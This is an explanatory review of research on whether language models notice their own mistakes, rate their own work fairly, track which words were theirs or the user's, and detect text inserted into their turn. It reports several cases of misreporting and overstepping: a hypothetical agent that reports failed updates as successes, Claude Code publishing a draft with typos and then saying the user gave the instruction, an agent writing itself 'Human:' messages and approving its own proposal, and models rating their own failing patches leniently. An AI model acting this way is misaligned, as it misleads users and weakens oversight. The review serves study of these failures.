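In written maths, a model usually has only its own judgment to spot a wrong step. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by running commands or editing files, often gets a message when something fails. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works well with this kind of feedback. But the message covers only what the tool can detect. A program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing, in which case the agent has to rely on its own judgment again.

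Agents usually also have to report what they did, and a false report doesn't show whether the agent noticed the failure. Suppose an agent has to update 100 customer records, 20 of the updates fail, and it reports that all went well. It may have overlooked the error messages, or seen them and left them out. In a long job, compaction may also have removed the messages before the agent wrote its report. Better checking would help if the agent overlooked the messages, but not if it saw them and left them out.

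What the agent writes as it works can help to distinguish these cases. If it mentions 15 of the 20 failures as they happen but only 5 in its report, it noticed at least 10 of the failures it left out. Any failures it never mentioned remain ambiguous, since an agent can notice a failure without writing about it. A direct question at the end, such as whether any of the updates failed, would help with those. If the agent then lists failures it had left out, the information was still available to it when it wrote the report.

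A model can also notice a mistake and say so without fixing it, as when Claude Haiku called its farm a critical mistake and kept building it.

Developers could train agents to admit more failures, but an agent could admit every real failure by reporting all 100 updates as failed. The test therefore also has to count how many of the 80 successful updates the agent wrongly reports as failed. If the agent admits 18 of the 20 real failures and wrongly reports 4 of the 80 successes, its d' is about 2.9. If it wrongly reports 60 of the 80, its d' is about 0.6, even though it admits the same number of real failures.

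## Are models worse at catching a mistake when it is their own?

A model that misses a mistake in its own reply may be unable to recognise it, or it may easily recognise the same mistake in someone else's words. To test this, a researcher can place the same mistake once in the model's turn and once in the user's. If the model catches it only in the user's turn, its error monitoring depends partly on a source judgment about who wrote the words.

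### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how 14 open models, none of them in a reasoning mode, responded to the same error in their own reply and in the user's message. In the simplest kind of item, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the error is "The answer is 3." In one version, that sentence begins the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, it ends the user's message, and the model answers in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ended its reply without comment in the first version but explained in the second that the answer is 2.

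The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that a language model really made. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply reached the right final answer. Tsui then calculated the "self-correction blind spot", which is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

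Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to 65.2 per cent of the school maths problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9 per cent when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971, which means that moving the error to its own turn eliminated about 97 per cent of its corrections. A blind spot of 0 would mean that the position of the error made no difference. Because the measure is relative, it can be large even if a model corrects few errors in either position. On the harder problems, for example, Llama's accuracy was 18.1 per cent with the error in the user's message and 2.0 per cent with it in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.889.

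The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across the 14 models. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including in a version where Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
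| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 14B corrected 0.4 per cent. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 per cent.

A model that corrects an error in the user's message must have the knowledge to do so, so Tsui concludes that these models often have the ability but don't use it. That seems right. But the two versions also differ in what the model has to do next. When the error is in its own turn, the model has already given a complete answer and can stop. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 is almost asking for a correction. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the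 conversation, and makes no claim about authorship.

### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a word that made a model doubt everything would score as well as one that helped it find mistakes. In Theron's experiment, inserted doubt also made models abandon correct work. The "Wait" result shows that the models can correct these errors when something prompts them to, but it doesn't show that they can tell when a correction is needed.

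Tsui's explanation is that ordinary chat models are trained on few examples of self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in the example replies that developers use to turn a language model into a chat model. The median reply contained none in each of five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Reasoning models write much longer replies, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not all.

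To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples were not about maths, so the model had not simply learned more maths. On the school problems, its accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. But its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent, which also reduced the blind spot. Without that fall, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44 per cent instead of 35.

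Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected slightly more errors in their own turn than in the user's. Qwen3 is the most informative case because it can answer with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of problems, the 14B version corrected 11.7 per cent of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 84.3 per cent with it. With "Wait" but no reasoning, it corrected 86.8 per cent. Both modes use the same weights, so training on corrections evidently removes the blind spot only in modes where the model has learned to use corrections.

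Tsui also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by averaging the difference between their activations in the two versions of each problem. When Llama read an error in its own turn, shifting its activations towards the "user's message" side raised its accuracy on school maths from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

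### Mistakes the models really made

The model under test would probably not have made most of these errors, such as answering that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui therefore also collected real mistakes by three small models, Qwen2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message.

The blind-spot formula is useless here because Tsui selected mistakes that the model had left uncorrected, so the model's accuracy on them in its own turn must be zero. If the model corrects even one of them when it appears in the user's message, the formula gives a blind spot of 100 per cent.

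Models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of these real mistakes when they seemed to come from the user, depending on the model and the set of problems. Under the same conditions, Llama corrected 65.2 per cent of the planted errors in school maths. The real mistakes came partly from harder problems, but leaving out the two hardest sets raised Llama's correction rate only from 9.9 to 12.4 per cent.

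Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as a lower bound on the share of real mistakes that a model knew enough to catch. Even that may be too high, because the sample contains only failures, so any change to the prompt could produce some right answers by chance, with no right answers to lose. These small models still miss most of their real mistakes when the mistakes appear to be someone else's. Gemma was more lenient towards its own wrong trivia answers than towards GPT-4o's, but this may similarly reflect what it knew, not who wrote them.

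The same caution applies to the reasoning models' results. DeepSeek's small Llama-based model corrected 59.9 per cent of the school maths errors that Tsui planted in its own turn, but it did not correct most of its own wrong first answers on Kang and colleagues' harder problems.

### When the model has to check

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed the difference in what the model had to do next by always giving it the same task. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a passage marked as the model's own reasoning, then asked the model to audit that reasoning and name any mistake. In some versions they also repeated the claim just before the request, as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on maths or logic, with 30 problems for each of 12 combinations of model and subject. They used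 only problems on which the model had at first carried on without correcting the claim.

Repeating the claim under an outside label made the models name and reject it significantly more often in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never named the mistake in a maths problem when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 86.7 per cent of the time when the claim also appeared as a memory entry.

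Repetition alone could draw attention to the claim, so Chen and colleagues varied the form of the second copy for Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Second copy of the wrong claim | Maths mistakes named |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In a system message with a nonsense label | 30.0% |
| In brackets or tags, with no role | 33–40% |
| In a user's message | 43.3% |
| In a system message labelled "memory" | 70.0% |

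Chen and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the role, but the table only partly supports this. A system message with a nonsense label did no better than brackets or tags with no role, while meaningful labels such as "note", "context" and "retrieved" raised the figure to between 50 and 63 per cent. A label that marks the claim as a separate statement, which the model can refer to and reject, may matter as much as whose turn the claim appears in. Chen and colleagues call this "addressability". With only 30 problems per row, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

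Naming a mistake was also quite separate from repairing it. Llama reached the right final answer 70 per cent of the time even when it never named the error. With the memory entry, it named most of the errors but got 56.7 per cent of the final answers right, a drop that was not statistically significant. So part of models' apparent failure to notice their own mistakes is a failure to mention them. Tsui's benchmark is less open to this objection because it scores final answers.

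Results for the reasoning models in this study were mixed. DeepSeek's R1 named every error under every condition, though the sample was small (57 trials). Qwen3 30B named about half of the errors in its own reasoning, and that rate was 30 points higher with the memory label.

Chen and colleagues also argue that "Wait" is incidental, because a user message that began with "Wait" worked no better than one without it. However, Tsui put the word in the model's own turn, so there was no change of role, and it still had a large effect.

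### Rating one's own work

These planted errors don't show how a model treats work it produced itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. Sometimes the model rated a patch in a new conversation, where the patch was in the user's message. Other times it rated the patch in the same reply where it wrote it, or in a follow-up to that reply.

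In the new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model gave its ratings in a follow-up, and to 0.89 when it gave them in the same reply. If the ratings follow bell curves, those values correspond to a d' of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. The ratings rose mainly for the failing patches, so the model became both more lenient and less sensitive to the difference between working and failing patches.

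The effect seems to occur only when the work is the model's own and appears in the model's own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that made them look like its own. When ten models rated their own and one another's patches, the inflation appeared mainly in their ratings of their own. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code, while leaving the code in the user's message, typically changed the average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten.

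The effect was weak and often reversed on text that the models had not written. Khullar and colleagues placed essays by others in the models' own turns and asked the models how harmful the essays were. Three of the ten models became more lenient and seven became harsher, with Gemma 3 27B the harshest by far.

Newer models also differ in how they judge their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical conversations, including their own. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own an average of 0.89 places higher than outside judges did, while Claude Opus scored its own more harshly than they did. The study didn't vary whose turn the work appeared in, so it measures a general preference and can't show whether that matters.

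### Review in a fresh session

If a model judges its work better outside the conversation that produced it, starting a new conversation should help it find errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The model reviewed every piece under four conditions, in three runs.

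Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the review found).

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
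| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). The most important comparison here is with a single review in the original session, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

Song's first version had claimed that it did. The corrected version excludes one run of the single same-session review because 92 per cent of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been real model output. Including the run would make the advantage significant again. The fresh session ranked first in only one of the three runs.

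Language could also have skewed the comparison in favour of either side. The original sessions wrote their reviews in Korean and the fresh ones wrote theirs in English, while the software matched the findings against a Korean answer key.

The small difference doesn't necessarily conflict with Khullar and colleagues' results. Song's reviewers had to find inserted errors, while Khullar and colleagues mostly found leniency towards work that a model had produced itself. A test of fresh sessions on a model's natural mistakes could show a larger difference.

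### Habit, favour or missing examples

Models may miss errors in their own turn because they tend to stay consistent with the text already there. This would explain why a model that has apparently said "The answer is 3" stops there, and why inserting one word can change what it writes next. Chen and colleagues found something similar with problems that Qwen 2.5 72B had solved correctly. The model adopted a wrong number about 83 per cent of the time when it was planted in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when it came from an outside message.

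*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides some indirect support. Llama 3.1 70B was more certain about what to write next after text it had written itself than after text by other models, and more certain still when the text appeared in its own turn. The version without chat training showed neither effect, so the extra certainty seems to come from chat training. The experiment used only 20 prompts and didn't test whether greater certainty makes a model miss errors.

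A habit of continuing can't easily explain the code ratings, because GPT-5 had to give a rating in every format and its leniency largely disappeared when another model had written the code. A bias towards its own work fits these results better, but the bias must depend on something other than a statement of authorship, since telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. Such a bias also can't explain the planted errors, unless labelling a turn as the model's is enough to make the model treat someone else's words as its own.

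The lack of corrections in training may cause the habit, so the two explanations are compatible. A model that has rarely seen a writer stop and correct a mistake will probably carry on after making one. The reduction in Llama's blind spot after further training supports this, as do the results for reasoning models. But GPT-5, a reasoning model, was still lenient towards its own failing patches. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Training on corrections may therefore teach a model to revisit an error in its reply without making it a stricter judge of work it has finished.

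## Can a model keep track of which words were its own and which the user's?

In the experiments on errors in different turns, researchers varied who seemed to have written a text but didn't ask the model whose words it was reading. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked directly in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task closely modelled on experiments with people. They tested six open models released between December 2024 and April 2025. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, each size in a standard form and in a form trained to work with rounded weights (QAT). The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, a "mixture of experts" that has more weights than any of the others but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

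In each trial the model receives a pair of words. Sometimes the pair is complete, such as "bread" and "butter", and the model has to repeat the second word. Otherwise the second word is blank, and the model has to fill in a word of its own. The model also rates how related the two words are, from 0 to 100. It then has to label the second word "external" (given) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence in that label from 1 to 6.

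### Judging the word at once

In the immediate test, the models judged each word just after writing it. The test had two versions, one with all the steps in a single reply and one with the steps spread over four successive turns. In each version, each model judged 144 given words and 144 of its own.

All six models identified all their own words. This is weak evidence of source monitoring, because the message with the blank was still close by, and a model that called every word its own would also have scored 100 per cent. Results on the given words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4 per cent of them right in the single-reply version and all of them over four turns, while the standard Gemma 12B got only 47.9 per cent over four turns.

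Most of the mistakes followed a misreading, such as writing "knife" when the given word was "butter". If the model then says the word was its own, that counts as an error, even though the model did make up "knife". When the models had copied the given word correctly, they usually got the source right. The researchers estimated this accuracy statistically, and for the five models with reliable estimates it was between 91 and nearly 100 per cent.

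Gemma 12B's results show that misreading wasn't the only problem. In the single-reply version, it misread 63 per cent of the given words but correctly judged the source of all 53 that it copied properly. Over four turns, it misread only 10 per cent but recognised just 53.5 per cent of the properly copied words as given. Ranjan and colleagues call this barely above chance, but a model that was guessing would also have mislabelled about half of its own words, and Gemma mislabelled none. It could partly tell the sources apart but was strongly biased towards answering "internal".

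### Judging after a delay

In the delayed test, the model first went through 10 or 20 word pairs in one conversation, half of them complete and half with a blank to fill in. It then received new instructions and saw only the first word of each pair, such as "bread", and had to say whether the second word had been given or was its own. For each model at each length, Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations without feedback and 200 with feedback after every answer, which produced 72,000 judgments.

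The table shows average accuracy across the six models. The d' and c values are calculated from those averages, and a negative c means a bias towards answering "external".

| | Given words right | Own words right | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without feedback, the models did better on words they were given than on their own, the opposite of the result in the immediate test. Their rates are almost the same as those of the invented model that took turns with a user. Little sensitivity and a strong bias towards attributing words to the other party explain both sets of rates.

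Between the two tests, the models became much worse at telling the sources apart, and their bias switched from "internal" to "external". The switch in bias reversed the advantage. The clearest case is Gemma 27B QAT, which called all of its own words external in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback.

Without feedback, most of the models had a sensitivity (d') near zero, so most of the average comes from Llama 3.3, which scored 2.01 in conversations with 10 pairs and 1.62 in those with 20. The usual adjustment that keeps d' finite also caps it at about 2.8 for the shorter conversations and 3.4 for the longer ones. Llama 3.3 therefore did well on the shorter conversations, and its performance dropped more on the longer ones than the raw scores suggest.

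Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for given words as consistent with the theory of human source judgments, in which things that come from outside leave richer perceptual traces. The accuracy figures can't support this interpretation, because a model that always answered "external" would show an even larger advantage for given words without having any such traces.

Misreading can't explain the delayed results either, because it affects only given words, and the models did worse on words they had produced themselves. Without feedback, they were right only 79.1 per cent of the time even on given words they had copied correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent on those they had misread.

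### Feedback and confidence

In the feedback condition, each new message began with feedback on whether the model's previous answer was right. During the test, the feedback also included the correct source. Earlier, while the model was working through the pairs, the feedback after a given word described the trial as "a perceived trial type", so the conversation contained a written statement of that word's source.

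Feedback made the models more willing to call a word their own. Accuracy on their own words rose by 18 points and accuracy on given words fell by 20, which removed the bias but left average sensitivity slightly lower. On average, feedback did little more than shift the models' cut-off for claiming a word, though Ranjan and colleagues suggest it did more.

The average combines opposite effects in individual models, though. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3's d' rose to 2.28, while Gemma 12B's fell to −0.95. A negative d' means that the model called its own words external more often than it did the words it was given. An unbiased judge with Gemma 12B's d' would be right about 32 per cent of the time. Reversing the answers would give a d' of 0.95, so they did contain information about the sources, but with the labels swapped.

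The design may have contributed a little to the inversion. Each short test contained five words of each kind, so after feedback on one word, the next was slightly more likely to come from the other source. A model that always repeated the source given in the last feedback would be wrong five times out of nine. But that would produce a d' of only about −0.3, so it can't account for most of the effect.

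In the immediate test, the models were generally more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, though not in every version. The gamma correlation between Gemma 12B's confidence and its accuracy was 0.77 when it did everything in one reply and −0.28 over four turns. In the delayed test, confidence hardly tracked accuracy. Within a conversation, the average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Right answers were rated 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence ratings varied far more with which model had answered than with whether the answer was right.

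Llama 3.3 showed the most striking split between d' and confidence. It had its best d' with feedback in the shorter conversations, but its confidence there separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34. This is less bad than it looks, because Ranjan and colleagues attribute the figure to Llama having different levels of confidence for the two sources, and among given words alone, feedback made its confidence track accuracy better.

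### How the models compare with people

An earlier study tested people on the same material, word pairs based on lists that psychologists use to induce false memories. People also tended to say they had been given words they had come up with themselves, and they were as confident when they misattributed an imagined word as when they attributed one correctly. Despite this shared bias, people can tell the sources apart well above chance on such tasks, while most of these models were close to guessing after a delay.

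People also usually remember something better when they have handled it themselves. In *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions*, Cooper, Plaisted-Grant and colleagues (2016) found this benefit for both recognition and source memory, in adults with and without autism. The speakers in Raye and Johnson's word conversation had a similar advantage over the listeners.

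Feedback also seems to affect people and models differently. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) reported in a conference poster (*Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*) that people got better at identifying imagined items, and at judging their own answers about them, when feedback was on accuracy rather than speed. The models also got better at identifying their own words, but their confidence judgments got worse. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the human studies differ in design and number of trials. In both people and models, an improvement on imagined items alone could also come from a change in bias.

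### Does the number of active weights matter?

Llama 4 is the largest of the six models but did no better than some much smaller ones. Ranjan and colleagues infer that performance depends on how many weights a model uses at a time, not how many it has in total.

In the delayed test, the models do rank in order of their active weights (12, 17, 27 and 70 billion). The odds of a correct answer were higher than the standard Gemma 12B's by a factor of 1.22 for Gemma 12B QAT, 1.46 for Llama 4, 1.48 and 1.61 for the two versions of Gemma 27B, and 4.53 for Llama 3.3.

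But four sizes would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and the QAT versions aren't really separate models. Llama 4 and Gemma 27B QAT are nearly tied, so the pattern depends mostly on Llama 3.3, which may have done better for another reason, such as its training. These odds also mix sensitivity with bias. With only one mixture-of-experts model in the sample, the study can't separate the effect of the number of active weights from that of each expert's size, which Ranjan and colleagues also propose as the cause. A better test would compare several dense and mixture-of-experts models from one family, trained on the same data.

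### Why fail when the conversation is still there?

The turn labels don't show where a word came from in this experiment, because the model wrote the second word of each pair in its own turn, whether it had made the word up or copied it. The whole conversation should still be in the context window, but to find the source of "butter", the model has to locate the user's message containing "bread" and check whether "butter" or a blank came next.

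The model also has to understand that the question is about the missing word. The first word always came from the user, so a model that mistakenly judged the word in front of it would answer "external" every time, producing the kind of bias most of the models showed. Llama 3.3 may have tracked the sources better than the others, or it may have understood the question better. Asking the models to write down the second word before judging it would help distinguish between these explanations.

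Part of the conversation may also have been missing from the models' context. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for running open models locally, and used its default context window length. Ollama's *FAQ* lists the default as 2,048 tokens, but version 0.6.7 raised it to 4,096, according to a code note by tidely in *ollama*. When a conversation exceeds the limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages without warning, according to FAUN.dev's *The Context Window*. Each feedback message takes up roughly 100 tokens, so in a conversation with 20 pairs and 20 questions, the feedback alone could nearly fill even the larger window. Ranjan and colleagues don't report the version or the number of tokens, so it is unclear whether any pairs were lost.

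Missing messages are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most of the models were near chance even in the shortest conversations, with 10 pairs and no feedback, and Llama 3.3 did well with the same software. Models can also use a long conversation badly even when all of it is available. Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models rely too much on the latest turn and neglect the middle ones, though the study measured answer quality rather than source judgments.

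The delayed test shows that most of these models answered the source question badly with these prompts, but not whether they had lost the information, failed to look it up or misunderstood the question. Ranjan and colleagues call the ability they tested self-knowledge, but they didn't check whether a second model could do as well from the same transcripts. A model could also do better than chance by guessing that the most closely related pairs were its own, because the models rated their own pairs as about 13 points more related than the given ones.

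### Mix-ups in ordinary use

Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have complained that it attributes its own words to them. Dwyer, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking it to list the worst typos in a draft article. It found five, told itself that they were intentional and that it should publish the article, and then published it. When he questioned this, it replied that he had given the instruction.

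Dwyer suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's text as the user's. If so, the model had read its context correctly, even though its reply was false. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he adds that people have reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, often near the limit of the context window. These reports make his explanation less certain.

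Edward James Young, posting on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Code, left alone to monitor training runs, wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" and then acted on them. He saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter reported a case in which the agent approved its own proposal to save some changes. When the user said he hadn't typed the approval, the agent agreed that the message wasn't his and disregarded it.

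*Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation* is a similar complaint about a search assistant. The model insisted that the user was "showing" it search results that it had found itself. Here too, the software may have put the results in the user's turn.

Nobody knows how often models confuse their own words with the user's, and people are more likely to report the cases that do damage. To tell whether an error came from the model or from wrong labels, one would need the exact text the model received, including the markers between turns.

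A model may also misattribute work it did jointly with the user. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) describes a long session in which he and a model wrote a document together. When he asked whether "we" were sneaking other material into the methods section, the model answered that "you've been sneaking" it in. Bensen argues that the model had lost track of its share in the work, and that nothing in the architecture of such models forces them to keep track of speakers. The example comes from his own session, he alone classified it, and one pronoun could be a slip of style. Still, because the right answer was "both", a test that offers only "mine" and "yours" would miss this kind of error.

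### Conversations with more than two speakers

Researchers have also studied external source monitoring, or how well models distinguish between several speakers. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of over 12,000 items from recorded conversations and found that models could often follow what people said but not identify who said it. However, a model working from recordings may have to tell voices apart, which it doesn't have to do with text that labels each speaker.

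Models can do well when speakers are labeled. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), language models working only from text predicted who would speak next in a meeting better than people did. But this task depends a lot on the recent conversation, and it doesn't test whether a model remembers who made a remark an hour earlier.

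For longer group conversations, developers often give a model a separate memory. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) stores the original messages, labelled by speaker, alongside notes on each person and on the group. The system answered 71.5 per cent of 305 test questions correctly when a large model wrote the notes, and about 68 per cent when a small model trained for the job wrote them. It depends on accurate speaker labels from the start, so these figures measure how well it stores and uses source information it is given.

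Correctly labelling who wrote a passage may not show where its content originally came from. If a user supplies a report, the model summarises it, and a later answer draws on the summary, the answer depends on both the model's words and the user's. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains from outside the model, working backwards from a passage through the turns it depended on. On 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, searching the whole transcript in one pass found 11 to 38 per cent of the sources, depending on the model, while tracing turn by turn found 82 to 94 per cent. These figures measure how well researchers can reconstruct the chain, and the models' own reports of their sources might be more or less accurate.

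### What a test of frontier models would need

Ranjan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or any of the leading closed models, so their results may not hold for these. A frontier model might get nearly everything right with 10 pairs, which would leave too few mistakes to analyse. The test would then need longer conversations, and the experimenters would have to confirm that every pair was still in the context window.

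They would also have to record whether the system kept the model's reasoning. Young notes that many systems discard it when a new user turn begins, though recent Claude models keep it by default. A model that thought of several words before choosing one might therefore have a record of that choice in one set-up but not in another.

The experimenters could separate the possible causes of failure by asking some models to quote the original message before judging who supplied the word. If a model quotes the blank correctly and still attributes the word to the user, it has found the evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion. The experimenters could also match the given words to the model's own by taking them from the same model's output in other conversations, which would remove relatedness as a clue. Having a second model judge the same transcripts would then show how much of the score came from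 the text alone.

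## Can a model tell when someone else has written part of its reply?

In Ranjan and colleagues' word test, the model had written everything in its own turn, including the words it copied from the user. With a prefill, someone else has written the words in the model's turn. A model that judges sources by the turn labels will attribute all of this text to itself and be wrong every time. Prefills are therefore a clean test of source judgments, because a right answer has to come from something other than the label.

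Any model's ability to detect words it didn't write is limited, because the cache doesn't record who wrote a text. If an experimenter copies a model's answer and inserts it as a prefill after the same question in a new conversation, the model has no way to tell it from an answer it generated there. It can only detect a mismatch between the inserted words and what it would have been likely to write.

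A model could detect text inserted into its reply in two ways. It could check whether the style, format or opinions differ from its usual ones. It could also compare the text with what it was about to generate, since its processing of the conversation just before the insert may already contain the beginnings of an answer.

### Recognising one's own writing

The earliest studies tested only whether models can recognise their own writing from the text alone. They showed a model some text in a new conversation, where it had no access to the processing that produced the text.

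*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Each model was shown two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from those written by people. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the other two models. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were over 90 per cent accurate.

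The models did worse when they saw only one summary at a time. GPT-4 could still distinguish its own summaries to some extent, but it was very strongly biased against identifying them as its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were biased toward claiming summaries as their own.

Later results conflicted. Davidson and colleagues found in 2024 that models asked to pick out their own answers instead picked the ones they thought best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right on average 82 per cent of the time for the short texts and 72 per cent for the long ones, whereas always answering no would have scored 90 per cent.

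Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recognise their own writing, but a judge can score below 90 per cent and still have some ability. An unbiased judge with a d' of 1 would be right about 69 per cent of the time on this test. In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten and were right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Bias makes this result hard to interpret too, because a model that gives the same name for every text will score 10 per cent whether or not it can tell the texts apart. On the long texts, 97.7 per cent of the choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

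The models' written reasoning suggests where some of the bias came from. GPT-5 once leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it was unwise to claim a text without being certain. Another time it ruled itself out as the author on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. Several models associated good writing with the GPT and Claude families. These are judgments about plausibility, like attributing a statement to the newspaper most likely to have printed it.

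### Everyday preferences

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on text in the models' own turn. They started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to be tested.

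The researchers inserted text in one of three places:

- the start of the model's reasoning, broken off in the middle of a sentence
- the first 25 or so words of its answer, also broken off
- a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message asking for a final choice.

Some inserts argued for the model's usual preference and others against it. After the model had replied, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. In the standard version, the model under test had written the inserts itself, in a separate session where it was told to argue for a particular option.

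Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the inserts that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared. It flagged none of the text it had really written. For inserted reasoning, the balanced accuracy was

(35.2 + 100)/2 = 67.6 per cent.

The 100 is the share of its own replies that it correctly claimed.

If Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in about 650 genuine replies, its true false-alarm rate is probably under 0.5 per cent. With a hit rate of 35 per cent, that gives a sensitivity (d') of at least 2.2, assuming the bell curves used to calculate d' still fit far from their centres. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would catch about 86 per cent of the inserts. By this rough estimate, Opus 4.5 could distinguish the inserts from its own text quite well but said "not me" only when the evidence was very strong.

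The effect of changing the question supports this. In one run, the standard question gave a balanced accuracy of 72 per cent for inserted reasoning. Explaining how prefills work and what signs to look for raised it to 86 per cent, and letting the model reason before answering raised it to 96 per cent. Both changes may also have improved the model's sensitivity, since the first gave it more information and the second more computation. A question that didn't mention tampering lowered accuracy.

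Results for the other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 per cent of the reasoning inserts, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4 per cent across the three kinds of insert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

### What makes a model flag an insert

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserts without changing the argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds that a model would flag an insert by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Arguing against the model's preference had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds for Opus by 1.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, rephrasing had no effect, while arguing against its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

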